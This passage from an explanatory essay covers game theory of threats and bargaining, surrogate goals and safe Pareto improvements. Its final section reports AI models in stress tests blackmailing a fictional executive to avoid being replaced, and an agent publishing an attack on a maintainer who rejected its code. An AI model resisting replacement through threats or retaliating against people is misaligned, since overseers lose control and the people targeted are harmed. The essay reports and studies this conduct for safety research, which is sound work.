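DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that such a policy prevents conflict only if nearly everyone who bargains over high stakes adopts it, or if the other party chooses its own policy in response to yours. He doubts that either condition holds. If you refuse to let your policy depend on the other party's to avoid being exploited, the other party may do the same for the same reason. It may also expect many people to comply with an unconditional demand, and so demand more than its share.

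He distinguishes this from the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation and only need a way to rely on each other, such as the conditional programs described earlier. In Chicken or an extortion case, the parties want different outcomes, neither of which is wasteful, and a reliable way to commit helps each party insist on the outcome it prefers.

DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, because extreme demands are risky and a wider range of parties will accept fair ones. But he thinks the usual arguments are too confident, and they do rely on quite different assumptions.

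**Capable agents will reason alike.** If the threatener and the target know that they use the same procedure, neither can expect to get away with an aggressive demand, because the other will make one too. David Udell adds that an agent could beat a wiser opponent in a commitment race only by accident, by binding itself before it understood why binding was useful. This reply works only if the agents share a procedure and became capable before facing the decision. DiGiovanni points out that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently or notice different evidence. There is also no single best way to bargain that they would all discover, since what works depends on whom an agent has been bargaining with. Udell's accident also remains a concern, because the toddler made her threat without any theory of commitment, and a victim would suffer just as much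 from an accidental threat.

Even agents who reason alike might not agree that the target should win. The participant who wrote the programs guessed that two highly advanced agents would compromise halfway between their positions. If only one of them can harm the other, this could mean that the threatener makes half the threats he might have made and the target gives in to all of them. The participant disliked this result but saw no way to rule it out.

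**Targets can refuse together.** In the earlier example of a hundred targets, a threatener who always threatens loses money once 76 of them refuse, if he cannot tell which targets would pay. This deters him only if he considers how targets behave when choosing his policy. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that an agent might moderate its demands after seeing that most others accept only a roughly fair division. DiGiovanni answered that the reasoning also works in reverse, because a target who believes that many others are committed to high demands will find it risky to insist on fairness. In the running example, a target who thinks that more than one threatener in five is fixed does better to pay than to refuse them all. Depending on what people already expect, the result can therefore be a self-sustaining population of refusers whom nobody threatens, or an equally self-sustaining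 one of fixed threateners and targets who pay them.

Soto compares the extreme updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on one belief. An agent that always insists does very well against people who back down but loses heavily against people who don't, and it may not last long. Its policy protects targets only if threateners lose something when their threats fail, and either learn from those losses or go out of business. With a hundred targets, 24 of whom pay, a threatener loses only 120 while the targets together lose 40,400, so a threatener with savings could carry on for a long time. One whose threats cost nothing would have no losses to learn from. Soto adds that flexible agents may not last either, because others exploit them.

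### Threats that set the price

Even if both sides agree to divide things fairly, they may not agree that an extortionist's fair share is nothing. Under one respectable theory of bargaining, it is a large sum.

John Nash's first bargaining theory took the disagreement point as given. In 1953 he let the parties choose it. Each first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and is bound to do it. They then divide whatever they gain by agreeing. If they can pay each other in money, and value it equally, they share that gain equally. Let *M* be the largest total they can achieve together, and let *a* and *b* be what the first and second party would get if the talks failed. The first party then receives

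*M*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Each party therefore wants a disagreement point that is much worse for the other than for itself. In the running example, ignoring the 10 it costs to make the threat, the best total is 0, when he leaves her alone. If the talks fail and he does the harm, he is at −20 and she is at −500. The formula gives him (−20 + 500)/2 = 240 and her −240, so he collects 240 without hurting her. That payment is halfway between the 500 she would pay to avoid the harm and the −20 at which he would be indifferent to inflicting it. If the harm rises to 5,000, he collects 2,490.

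In 2013, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai derived the same division in a different way and named it the coco value, short for cooperation and competition. They split any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives half of their combined payoff, so both want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half of the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's coco value is what they get from cooperating fully in the first part plus what they can secure in the second. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) proves that a version of the coco principle leads to Nash's original solution if the result does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains.

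The coco value seems reasonable when nobody has a weapon. Alice and Bob sell hot dogs at a beach or an airport. Alone at the beach, Alice would earn 200 and Bob 100. Alone at the airport, each would earn half as much. If they go to the same place, each earns half of what they would earn there alone. They earn the most together, 250, if Alice takes the beach and Bob the airport. In the competitive part they both go to the beach, where she earns 100 and he earns 50, a difference of 50. Each gets half of the 250, and half of the difference is added to her share and subtracted from his. She gets 125 + 25 = 150 and he gets 125 − 25 = 100, so she pays him 50 to stay at the airport.

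But the same formula rewards anyone who finds a new way to hurt people. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the example of a party who acquires an option that he doesn't care about but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid. He can then demand $500 for not using it. So everyone has a reason to develop terrible weapons, even though nobody needs to fire them to benefit.

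Diffractor traces the problem to one of the Kalais' assumptions, that having more options never makes a player worse off. This is implausible in Chicken. Other drivers will swerve for someone whose car never had a steering wheel, but if he gets one, they will start to demand that he swerve sometimes. Similarly, a target might pay someone who, through no choice of his own, was forced to harm her unless she paid, but refuse someone who could have left her alone.

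Diffractor's first remedy was to replace the threats with what each party would do for its own benefit if the talks failed. An extortionist would go home, so the disagreement point would be 0 for both and he would get nothing. A commenter objected that an agent who can choose any policy can choose to do the harm after a breakdown, so a disagreement point that includes the harm can be realistic. The commenter added that this remedy gives the parties a reason to change their preferences before they bargain, like the man who learns to enjoy blowing up cars. Diffractor acknowledged a different weakness, that many games have several stable outcomes that could serve as the disagreement point.

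### The ROSE value

In September 2022 Diffractor proposed a second remedy, the ROSE value, whose name stands for random-order surplus extraction. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One player goes first and picks an action. He expects the other to respond with whatever is best for herself.
2. He offers to pay her just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead, and keeps the rest of that total. He picks his action to make this remainder as large as possible.
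3. She offers to guarantee him that amount if they both do what is best overall, and keeps everything else.
4. The players work out the result for both orders and take the average.

Suppose the threatener goes first. If he harms the target, she gets −500 whatever she does and the total is −520, so he gets −20. If he leaves her alone, he gets 0, so he prefers that. If she goes first, his best choice is still to leave her alone, so she has no reason to pay him. The ROSE value is 0 for both, whether the harm is 500 or 5,000.

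Diffractor proves that the result does not change if every player gets a free button that destroys any other player's utility. The players also achieve the largest possible total, and nobody gets less than they could secure on their own. In the hot-dog example, the formula gives Bob 75 instead of 100, so Alice pays him 25 to stay away from the beach.

Much of this resistance comes from the first step, because the player who goes second responds only to an action. Extortionists, however, announce a policy of doing harm unless the target pays. Diffractor acknowledges that such conditional threats still gain the threatener something. Suppose he can set up a machine that harms the target unless she hands over 100. If he goes first, he sets it up, and her best response is to pay the 100. If she goes first, he gets nothing, so his ROSE value is 50.

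The amount he gets depends on his demand and not directly on the harm, so a machine that did ten times the damage would still get him 50 for the same demand. But greater harm lets him demand more. If he sets the machine to do 500 of harm unless he gets 499, the formula gives him almost 250, slightly more than the coco value. The ROSE value therefore protects a target from somebody who merely owns a weapon, but not from somebody who has committed to using it unless his demand is met.

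The ROSE value is also harsh on honest traders. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal asked about a baker who can give a customer his bread or throw it away. Once the baker discussed earlier has baked the loaf, the coco value is 240, the same as for the threatener. The ROSE value is 0, so the customer needs to offer him only a token cent. If they agree on a price before he bakes, she has to cover the 10 he spends on baking, but she keeps all of the remaining benefit of 490. He can do better by refusing to bake unless she pays 100, but this is the same device as the threatener's machine. By the same calculation, it brings him 45, half of his usual profit of 90.

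To use the ROSE value, both parties must know each other's payoffs and agree that each is equally entitled to go first. Diffractor has proved that the value is the only one with certain natural properties in the simple case where one player can only pay. For other games, he is not satisfied with the assumptions such a proof requires, and he has not shown that agents would arrive at the value on their own. A target who adopts it has a reason to offer an ordinary extortionist nothing, but the extortionist may sincerely prefer the coco value and expect 240. They are then in the same position as the two AI systems with different definitions of bullying.

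### Stepping down together

In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested a procedure, quoted by DiGiovanni, for parties who disagree about fairness but want to avoid a fight. Each party starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists outcomes that are progressively worse for both parties, but especially for itself. In Yudkowsky's example, the list goes from an outcome worth 100 to each party to one worth 98 to the party making the list and 99 to the other, and then to one worth 96 and 98 respectively. The parties move down their lists until they find an outcome that is on both.

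Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100. Ann thinks a fair split is 60 for her and 40 for him, and Ben thinks it is 50 each. At each step, a party gives up 2 of its own share and takes 1 from the other's.

| Steps | Ann's list (Ann, Ben) | Ben's list (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| 5 | 50, 35 | 45, 40 |
| 10 | 40, 30 | 40, 30 |

They meet after ten steps. They have wasted 30, but both are better off than if they had fought and got nothing. Ann receives less than the 50 Ben was willing to give her, so she gained nothing by asking for more. If she had asked for 70, they would have met at 30 for her and 10 for Ben.

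Smaller penalties waste less. If each party takes from the other only a tenth of what it gives up itself, Ann and Ben meet at about 49 and 39. Stuart Armstrong proposed taking nothing, which would leave Ann with 50 and Ben with 40. But Ann would then get 50 however much she asked for, so she would have no reason to be moderate. Yudkowsky also advised stopping well before the end if the other side's idea of fairness is too lopsided, and falling back on what would happen without an agreement.

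The procedure could in principle serve a target of extortion. Suppose the threatener considers the coco value fair and starts at +240 for himself and −240 for her, while she starts at 0 for both. If each takes a hundredth as much from the other as it gives up, they meet at about −2 for him and −242 for her. He does slightly worse than if he had left her alone, even before counting the 10 he spent on the threat, and she loses about half of what the harm would have cost her. (The money she loses and he does not receive has to be destroyed, and both must be able to check that it was.)

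DiGiovanni objects that a confident opponent will not take part in the procedure. In his example, an AI called Clippy, whose goals differ from ours, faces one called Friendly, which shares them. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down if there is no procedure, and does not much mind a fight. It also foresees that Friendly will make tougher demands once the procedure has removed the danger of a damaging fight, so it opts out.

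Both considerations apply to the ransom example. If the target can lose at most 242 by refusing, her critical risk rises from 20 to 41 percent, so the threatener makes her more likely to refuse by agreeing to the procedure. He also does better on average by opting out if he thinks the chance of payment is above about 15 percent, and he would not have found the threat worth making unless he thought it was above 25 percent. He therefore has a reason to join only if his estimate has fallen below about 15 percent since he made the threat.

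The target could try to remedy this by promising to be no tougher if the threatener takes part than she would have been otherwise. DiGiovanni thinks this might work, but that the promise could be harder to verify than other commitments. The threatener would need to know what she would have done if she had expected to lose the full 500, and she will never be in that situation once he has agreed to take part.

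## Surrogate goals and other ways to make carried-out threats less harmful

Every method so far is meant to make threats rarer or less profitable, and none of them always works. A threatener may misjudge the target or refuse to believe her, and if he then carries out the threat, she loses 500. Another approach is to accept that threats will sometimes be carried out and reduce the harm they do. Yudkowsky's procedure for stepping down did this, but it also made refusing less harmful for the target, so a confident threatener would expect more refusals and not make the threat. A surrogate goal is meant to remove the harm while leaving the target as willing to pay as before.

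### The platinum sphere

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of work on the subject by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Before he does, she changes her values so that she also cares strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can then threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he makes the sphere, she will be horrified but still alive.

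People cannot easily change what they care about in this way, though Baumann wonders whether anger at flag-burning works a little like a surrogate goal. He thinks surrogate goals are more realistic for AI systems that control resources and could face extortion.

Suppose the target in the running example hands her money to an AI agent, which treats the sphere as a loss of 500. The threatener loses 10 by threatening to make the sphere and 20 by making it, the same as for the original threat.

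| Course of events | Threatener | Target, as the agent counts it | Target, as she counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays, whatever the threat | +90 | −100 | −100 |
| Agent refuses, he harms the target | −30 | −500 | −500 |
| Agent refuses, he makes the sphere | −30 | −500 | 0 |

If the agent faces a hundred threats, pays sixty and refuses forty, the threatener makes 4,200 whether the threats are against the target or the sphere. The target loses 26,000 if they are against her, but only the 6,000 in ransoms if they are against the sphere. Baumann acknowledges that the target still pays as many ransoms as before.

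If both threats cost the same to make, the threatener has no reason to prefer the sphere, so he needs a small inducement. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the agent cares slightly more about the new goal than about the old one. The agent could instead be slightly less willing to pay when someone threatens the target herself. If it pays 59 percent of the time in that case and 60 percent for the sphere, the threatener makes 40.8 on average from threatening the target and 42 from threatening the sphere. The drawback is that a threatener who overlooks the sphere then faces an agent that resists a little more than its owner wanted.

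### When the sphere draws the threat

A surrogate goal has to meet three conditions:

- The agent pays neither more nor less readily to protect the surrogate than it would have paid to protect the target.
- The threatener believes that the agent has the goal.
- The surrogate is not so cheap to threaten that it brings more threats.

If the agent gives in less readily to threats involving the sphere than to threats against the target, the threatener will go back to threatening the target. If it gives in more readily, he will make threats more often. The new goal should not change the agent's behaviour in other ways. Baumann chose an object that rarely occurs naturally so that the agent would not spend time searching for spheres. The goal could also apply only when the agent is threatened, but then the agent has to tell threats apart from trade.

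The surrogate goal must also be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would endanger both goals. Even with an unrelated surrogate, Bob might threaten both goals to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests making the agent's dislike grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one.

Making the new goal credible is harder. If Bob thinks it is a bluff, he will threaten Alice's life and she will be no better off. Once she has the goal, she also has a reason to hide it, because Bob cannot exploit a goal he has never heard of. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. He hopes that threateners will one day be able to run a faithful simulation of the agent to confirm that it has the goal.

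Even a threatener who believes the agent has the surrogate goal may doubt that its owner will let it pay. When he demands 100 and threatens to make a sphere, she can save the 100 by overruling her agent and letting him make the sphere. If he expects this, he will threaten her instead. So she has to make herself unable to overrule the agent, just as she would have to bind herself to make a flat refusal credible.

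The third condition concerns the threatener's costs, which can be lower for threats against the surrogate goal. Death threats are illegal, for example, while announcing that you will cast a platinum sphere is not. Suppose the target pays one threat in five. Threatening her directly then loses money, because the threatener needs a payment probability of 25 percent to break even. If threatening to cast the sphere costs only 2 and carrying out the threat costs 3, the break-even probability falls to about 5 percent. The threatener now makes 15.6 per threat on average, and the target loses an average of 20 to each threat that she would otherwise never have received.

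Threateners will ignore a surrogate that is too expensive to threaten. Baumann also worries that if adopting a surrogate costs threateners money, they might punish it by attacking the original goal, to discourage others from adopting one.

Getting the relative difficulty of the two threats right is hard because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is. This uncertainty favours the threatener because, if the agent responds equally to both threats, he can pick whichever is easier for him. The extra option may help him and cannot hurt him. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten as the original goal does, but gives no example of one.

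If it costs less to carry out a threat against the surrogate, the settlement payment can also rise, though the extra threats are the greater danger. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this effect with the Nash bargaining solution. For a threat certain to be carried out if the target doesn't pay, reducing the cost of carrying it out from 20 to 5 raises the payment from the 240 calculated earlier to 247.5.

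### Who chooses the surrogate

A single target can choose the surrogate goal, and the threatener can only decide whether to use it. Several targets may need to coordinate their choices. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to make Alice's sphere then puts pressure only on her, while a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, so Bob may still prefer to threaten her life.

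Baumann's solution is for everyone to use the same scheme for turning original goals into surrogates, so that people with the same goal get the same surrogate and people with different goals get different ones. He admits that this is a difficult coordination problem and that each party might gain by departing from the scheme. For instance, a rare surrogate might attract fewer threats.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it as unstable. An agent that really hates platinum spheres has the same reason to protect itself against threats involving them that Alice had for protecting her life, so it might adopt yet another surrogate goal or delete this one. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory. An updateless agent would not need to change its values, because it can respond to the sphere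 as if it mattered if that is the best policy.

### Improvements that need no forecast

An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if nobody is worse off in it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study people who let representatives play for them and can change the representatives' instructions. Write Π(*G*) for whatever outcome the representatives reach when they play game *G*. A second game *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, for every player *i*,

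*u*ᵢ(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) with certainty,

where *u*ᵢ is the original player's own valuation, not the one given to the representative.

In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
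|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions raise one. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army, and to treat both demanding the desert as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same four payoffs as in the top left corner of the table, so they should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

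Both countries can accept the new instructions without predicting what the commissions would have done, because whoever would have won the desert still wins it. Suppose someone instead proposes that both countries raise armies and refrain, for a payoff of 1 each. If Aliceland is confident that its commission would win the desert, it expects a payoff of almost 2 and will reject the proposal. Bobbesia may be just as confident and reject it too.

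Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that asking the two sides for their forecasts might not help, because each has a reason to say it expects to win, whatever it really believes.

The size of the gain depends on what the commissions would have done without the new instructions. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, there would have been a war one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both would always have demanded it, the payoff rises from −3 to 1.

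The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is less secure than it looks, because people often coordinate on options that stand out for their names or context, as Schelling showed. A commission also may not fear a meeting of two unarmed leaders as much as it would fear a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. The theorem then still holds, but fewer real disputes will count as having the same structure.

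Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can produce any safe Pareto improvement if playing the original game would give each side at least what it could guarantee itself.

### Why not simply refuse?

The commissions' new instructions require both countries to cooperate, but a target can adopt a surrogate goal alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise an objection to such one-sided improvements. A party that can bind its representative to play a different game could instead bind it to take the most profitable action.

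They illustrate the objection with two robots that share a resource and must each choose a project. The first owner can make every likely outcome better for both by promising that her robot won't steal and changing what it values. She would then get between 2 and 5, depending on which projects the robots choose. But she could instead commit her robot to the second project without stealing, even though that option looks less preferable. The other robot's best response would be to join it, and she would get 5 for certain.

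The same objection applies to ransom. A target who can credibly give her agent a surrogate goal could also credibly tell it never to pay. If the threatener checks her agent before he acts, she loses nothing by refusing, whereas with the surrogate goal she keeps paying ransoms. A safe Pareto improvement may still be worse than a third option, such as never paying, because the definition compares the new instructions only with the original ones.

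Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other party may already be committed to resisting any trick that leaves it worse off, or may want a reputation for resisting. The crime boss who punishes hypnotized mayors, for example, has a reason to punish a mayor who makes herself unable to pay, but not one whose surrogate goal leaves his income unchanged. Surrogate goals therefore make the most sense against threateners who examine the target's agent and would not let a refusal deter them. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying anything tougher, so that any punishment for the tougher measure falls on the surrogate.

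### Programs that renegotiate

Even when an improvement would help everyone, the sides may fail to agree on one because each holds out for a different version. In the desert example, the countries could replace war with any peaceful division, but each would prefer the one that gives it the oil. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines what self-interested players would agree to if they submit programs that can read each other.

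In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both principals get 0. Each principal may think the other's assistant will probably yield to a firm demand. Both then program their assistants to always insist on the slot worth 3 to them, and the meeting never happens.

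A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. It first checks whether the other program also renegotiates, then works out what the two defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding renegotiation if she is certain that the other program won't treat her worse for it.

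To make agreement more likely, each program can name a set of acceptable improvements, which may depend on the other program's set. The programs then choose from the improvements that appear in both sets. Under further assumptions, each player is willing to accept enough improvements to guarantee each of them a minimum payoff, which is the lowest that player would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example, the minimum is 1 for each principal instead of 0.

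This is because a player can offer this much without weakening her own position. The first principal's offer gives the second no more than 1, which he would also get in slot 1, her favourite. He therefore has no reason to turn down slot 1 in the hope of getting the offer instead, as he might if she offered him 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the minimum cannot be raised in general, because players may reasonably refuse to go further.

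The proof assumes that players know each other's payoffs, can read the programs exactly, and do not expect anyone to withdraw an offer because the other side has become more accommodating. It also assumes that players add the extra offers when they are indifferent to doing so, and it takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given. If both expect renegotiation, insisting on one's own slot is never worse than yielding, so both may insist every time. They still get 1 each, but they lose any chance of the better slots.

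This matters more for extortion. If the target can pay at most 100, her worst efficient outcome is −100, so the minimum would protect her from losing 500. But the threatener's minimum is 0, his payoff when he leaves her alone, so a refused threat would no longer cost him 30, and any chance of payment would make threatening worthwhile. If she could pay 500 or more, the minimum would not protect her at all, because paying that much is also efficient.

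### Keeping the danger in proportion

Unlike the commissions in the desert example, people who play for themselves cannot be told to dread a harmless outcome. If two drivers in Chicken knew that a coin toss would replace every crash, they would swerve less often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore reduce the damage while keeping the incentives in proportion. The drivers first agree on what they will do for each combination of "dare" and "swerve", and then each writes one of the two words on a piece of paper.

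| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The extra money comes from an option to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this option on his own. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, so the agreement prevents more than half of the crashes but has to leave some.

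Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several such methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made improvements much more common and larger. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result, an improvement exists in nearly every game where the total payoff is not fixed. These calculations do not test whether people would play the scaled-down game as they play the original.

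*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on promises that the parties can verify after the game, instead of instructions they must inspect in advance. This could help when the parties can't read each other's programs, though a party must still expect some penalty for breaking its promise.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to agents built on language models. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's agent is supposed to care just as much if she threatens to burn the $100 instead, which would cost her the same but do him no harm.

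They compared four methods:

- **Prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to give the same answers to threats of burning money as it gave to the equivalent ordinary threats.
- **Three-step prompting** asks the model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version.
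- **Three-step prompting with a trained translator** works the same way, but uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each step starts with a fresh context, so the model that decides whether to pay is never shown that the original threat was to burn money. This prevents it from reasoning that Bob won't be harmed and refusing to pay for that reason, as Bob himself would be tempted to do.

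The researchers tested the methods on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat to burn money that would cause an equally large loss. Fine-tuning and a three-step method were about equally good at getting models to respond to both threats in the same way, and both did far better than simple prompting. The researchers also checked how the models reacted to pointless threats, whether they tried to stop people burning money when nobody had made a threat, and how they performed on standard tests of ability and behaviour. The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it leaves a message unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning and simple prompting had strong unwanted effects in some tests and models.

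These results mainly concern the first condition, that the agent should pay neither more nor less readily. The agents could only give in or refuse, and all the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The scenarios also included the threats from the start, so the experiments do not show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The three-step method may have an advantage here, because its owner could publish the short program that connects the steps. A threatener would still have to trust the models that detect and rewrite his threat, and trust that Bob will not switch the program off when the demand arrives.

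## AI systems as targets, threateners and negotiators

Whether an AI agent needs a surrogate goal depends on how it responds to threats, and anyone who deploys an agent will also want to know whether it makes threats. Researchers have tested both, mostly with invented people and companies. Criminals and their victims have also started to use language models in real extortion cases.

### Models that blackmailed a fictional executive

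In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. The Daily Star's *Anthropic finds most top AI models resort to blackmail in stress tests* reports that each model worked alone inside a fictional company and could send emails without anyone's approval. The company's emails showed that new software was about to replace the model and that an executive was having an affair. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* adds that this executive was responsible for shutting the model down, and that the model had instructions to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions.

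| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), adapted scenario | 12% |
| o3 (OpenAI), adapted scenario | 9% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI), adapted scenario | 1% |

These were threats in the sense used here because the executive would have been better off if the model had never written to him, and because revealing the affair after a refusal would have gained the model nothing. An email takes almost no effort to send, and a model that is about to be replaced has little to lose, so even a small chance of success could make the threat worthwhile.

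The researchers put both a reason for blackmail and the material for it in the same inbox, and made blackmail the only way to avoid replacement. The rates therefore show what a model does in that situation, but not how often the situation would arise in ordinary work, and Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was untypical. The rates also count threats made, so they do not show whether a model would have carried one out.

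Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic thinks earlier models' tendency to blackmail came mainly from the text they were first trained on, and that later safety training failed to remove it because nearly all of that training was chat, without tasks in which the model uses tools.

The significance of a zero blackmail rate depends on how Anthropic removed the behaviour. Training a model on examples of resisting very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, it fell to 3 percent. A far smaller set of texts, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved more often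 than later models in unfamiliar ones. A perfect score on a well-known test therefore offers limited reassurance, and Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out that a model would choose to do something catastrophic.

Other models still blackmail in some versions of the test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a rerun on a version of the Qwen model that the researchers had specially trained. With no assigned goal, the model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs. When it was told that the mailbox was a live company account, it blackmailed in 8, 13 or 20 runs out of 120, depending on where the statement appeared, and chance could explain those differences. An instruction to put results above ethics raised the rate, but only when it appeared in the system prompt, where an operator gives a model its standing instructions. A model's behavior under neutral instructions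 may therefore be a poor guide to how it would act for an operator who puts results above ethics.

In one incident outside the laboratory, an AI agent punished someone without first making a threat. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library that requires a human to take part in any code contribution. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his account of rejecting code from an AI agent, which then published an angry attack on him. The agent later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. Other maintainers who read about the attack may hesitate to reject an agent's code, just as an extortionist's other victims learn from seeing one punished.

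### How models respond to threats

There is less evidence about models as targets. While preparing experiments on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models never gave in to threats, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign. The researchers suspect that such threats are rare in training text, where someone who makes even an odd threat, such as to bake very salty bread, probably has reason to think the target would mind.

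A threatener can exploit a model with this habit just by sending a message, without having any weapon. The researchers changed their prompts to correct both tendencies, so the payment rates in their main experiments do not show what the models would do by default.

Instructions also affect how AI agents bargain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models, like people, reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless they are told to act as purely rational maximisers. If this carries over to ransom demands, where refusing can lead to far larger losses, a company that gives its agent the seemingly prudent instruction to maximise profit may lead it to pay. The agent would then resemble the ultimatum game responder who accepts $1 and so is never offered more.

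Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, observed models under heavier pressure, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

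Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. The models took 268 actions at the nuclear level, ranging from raising the alert to launching weapons. The opponent responded with less aggression after 25 percent of these actions, and after 18 percent of those that involved using nuclear weapons.

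The design of the games partly explains why these models look like targets that never give in. Several scenarios included warnings that players who backed down could lose their allies or their regime, and every game had a winner. Many of the nuclear actions were attacks rather than conditional threats, so giving in would not necessarily have prevented the harm. The 650 decisions also came from only 21 games, so they are far from independent.

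Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Without a deadline, it announced restraint and kept its word, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. With a deadline, it struck hard as defeat approached, against opponents who had come to expect restraint. Extortionists set deadlines to frighten targets into paying, but in these games the model became more aggressive under a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the scenarios, because those with deadlines also differed in other ways.

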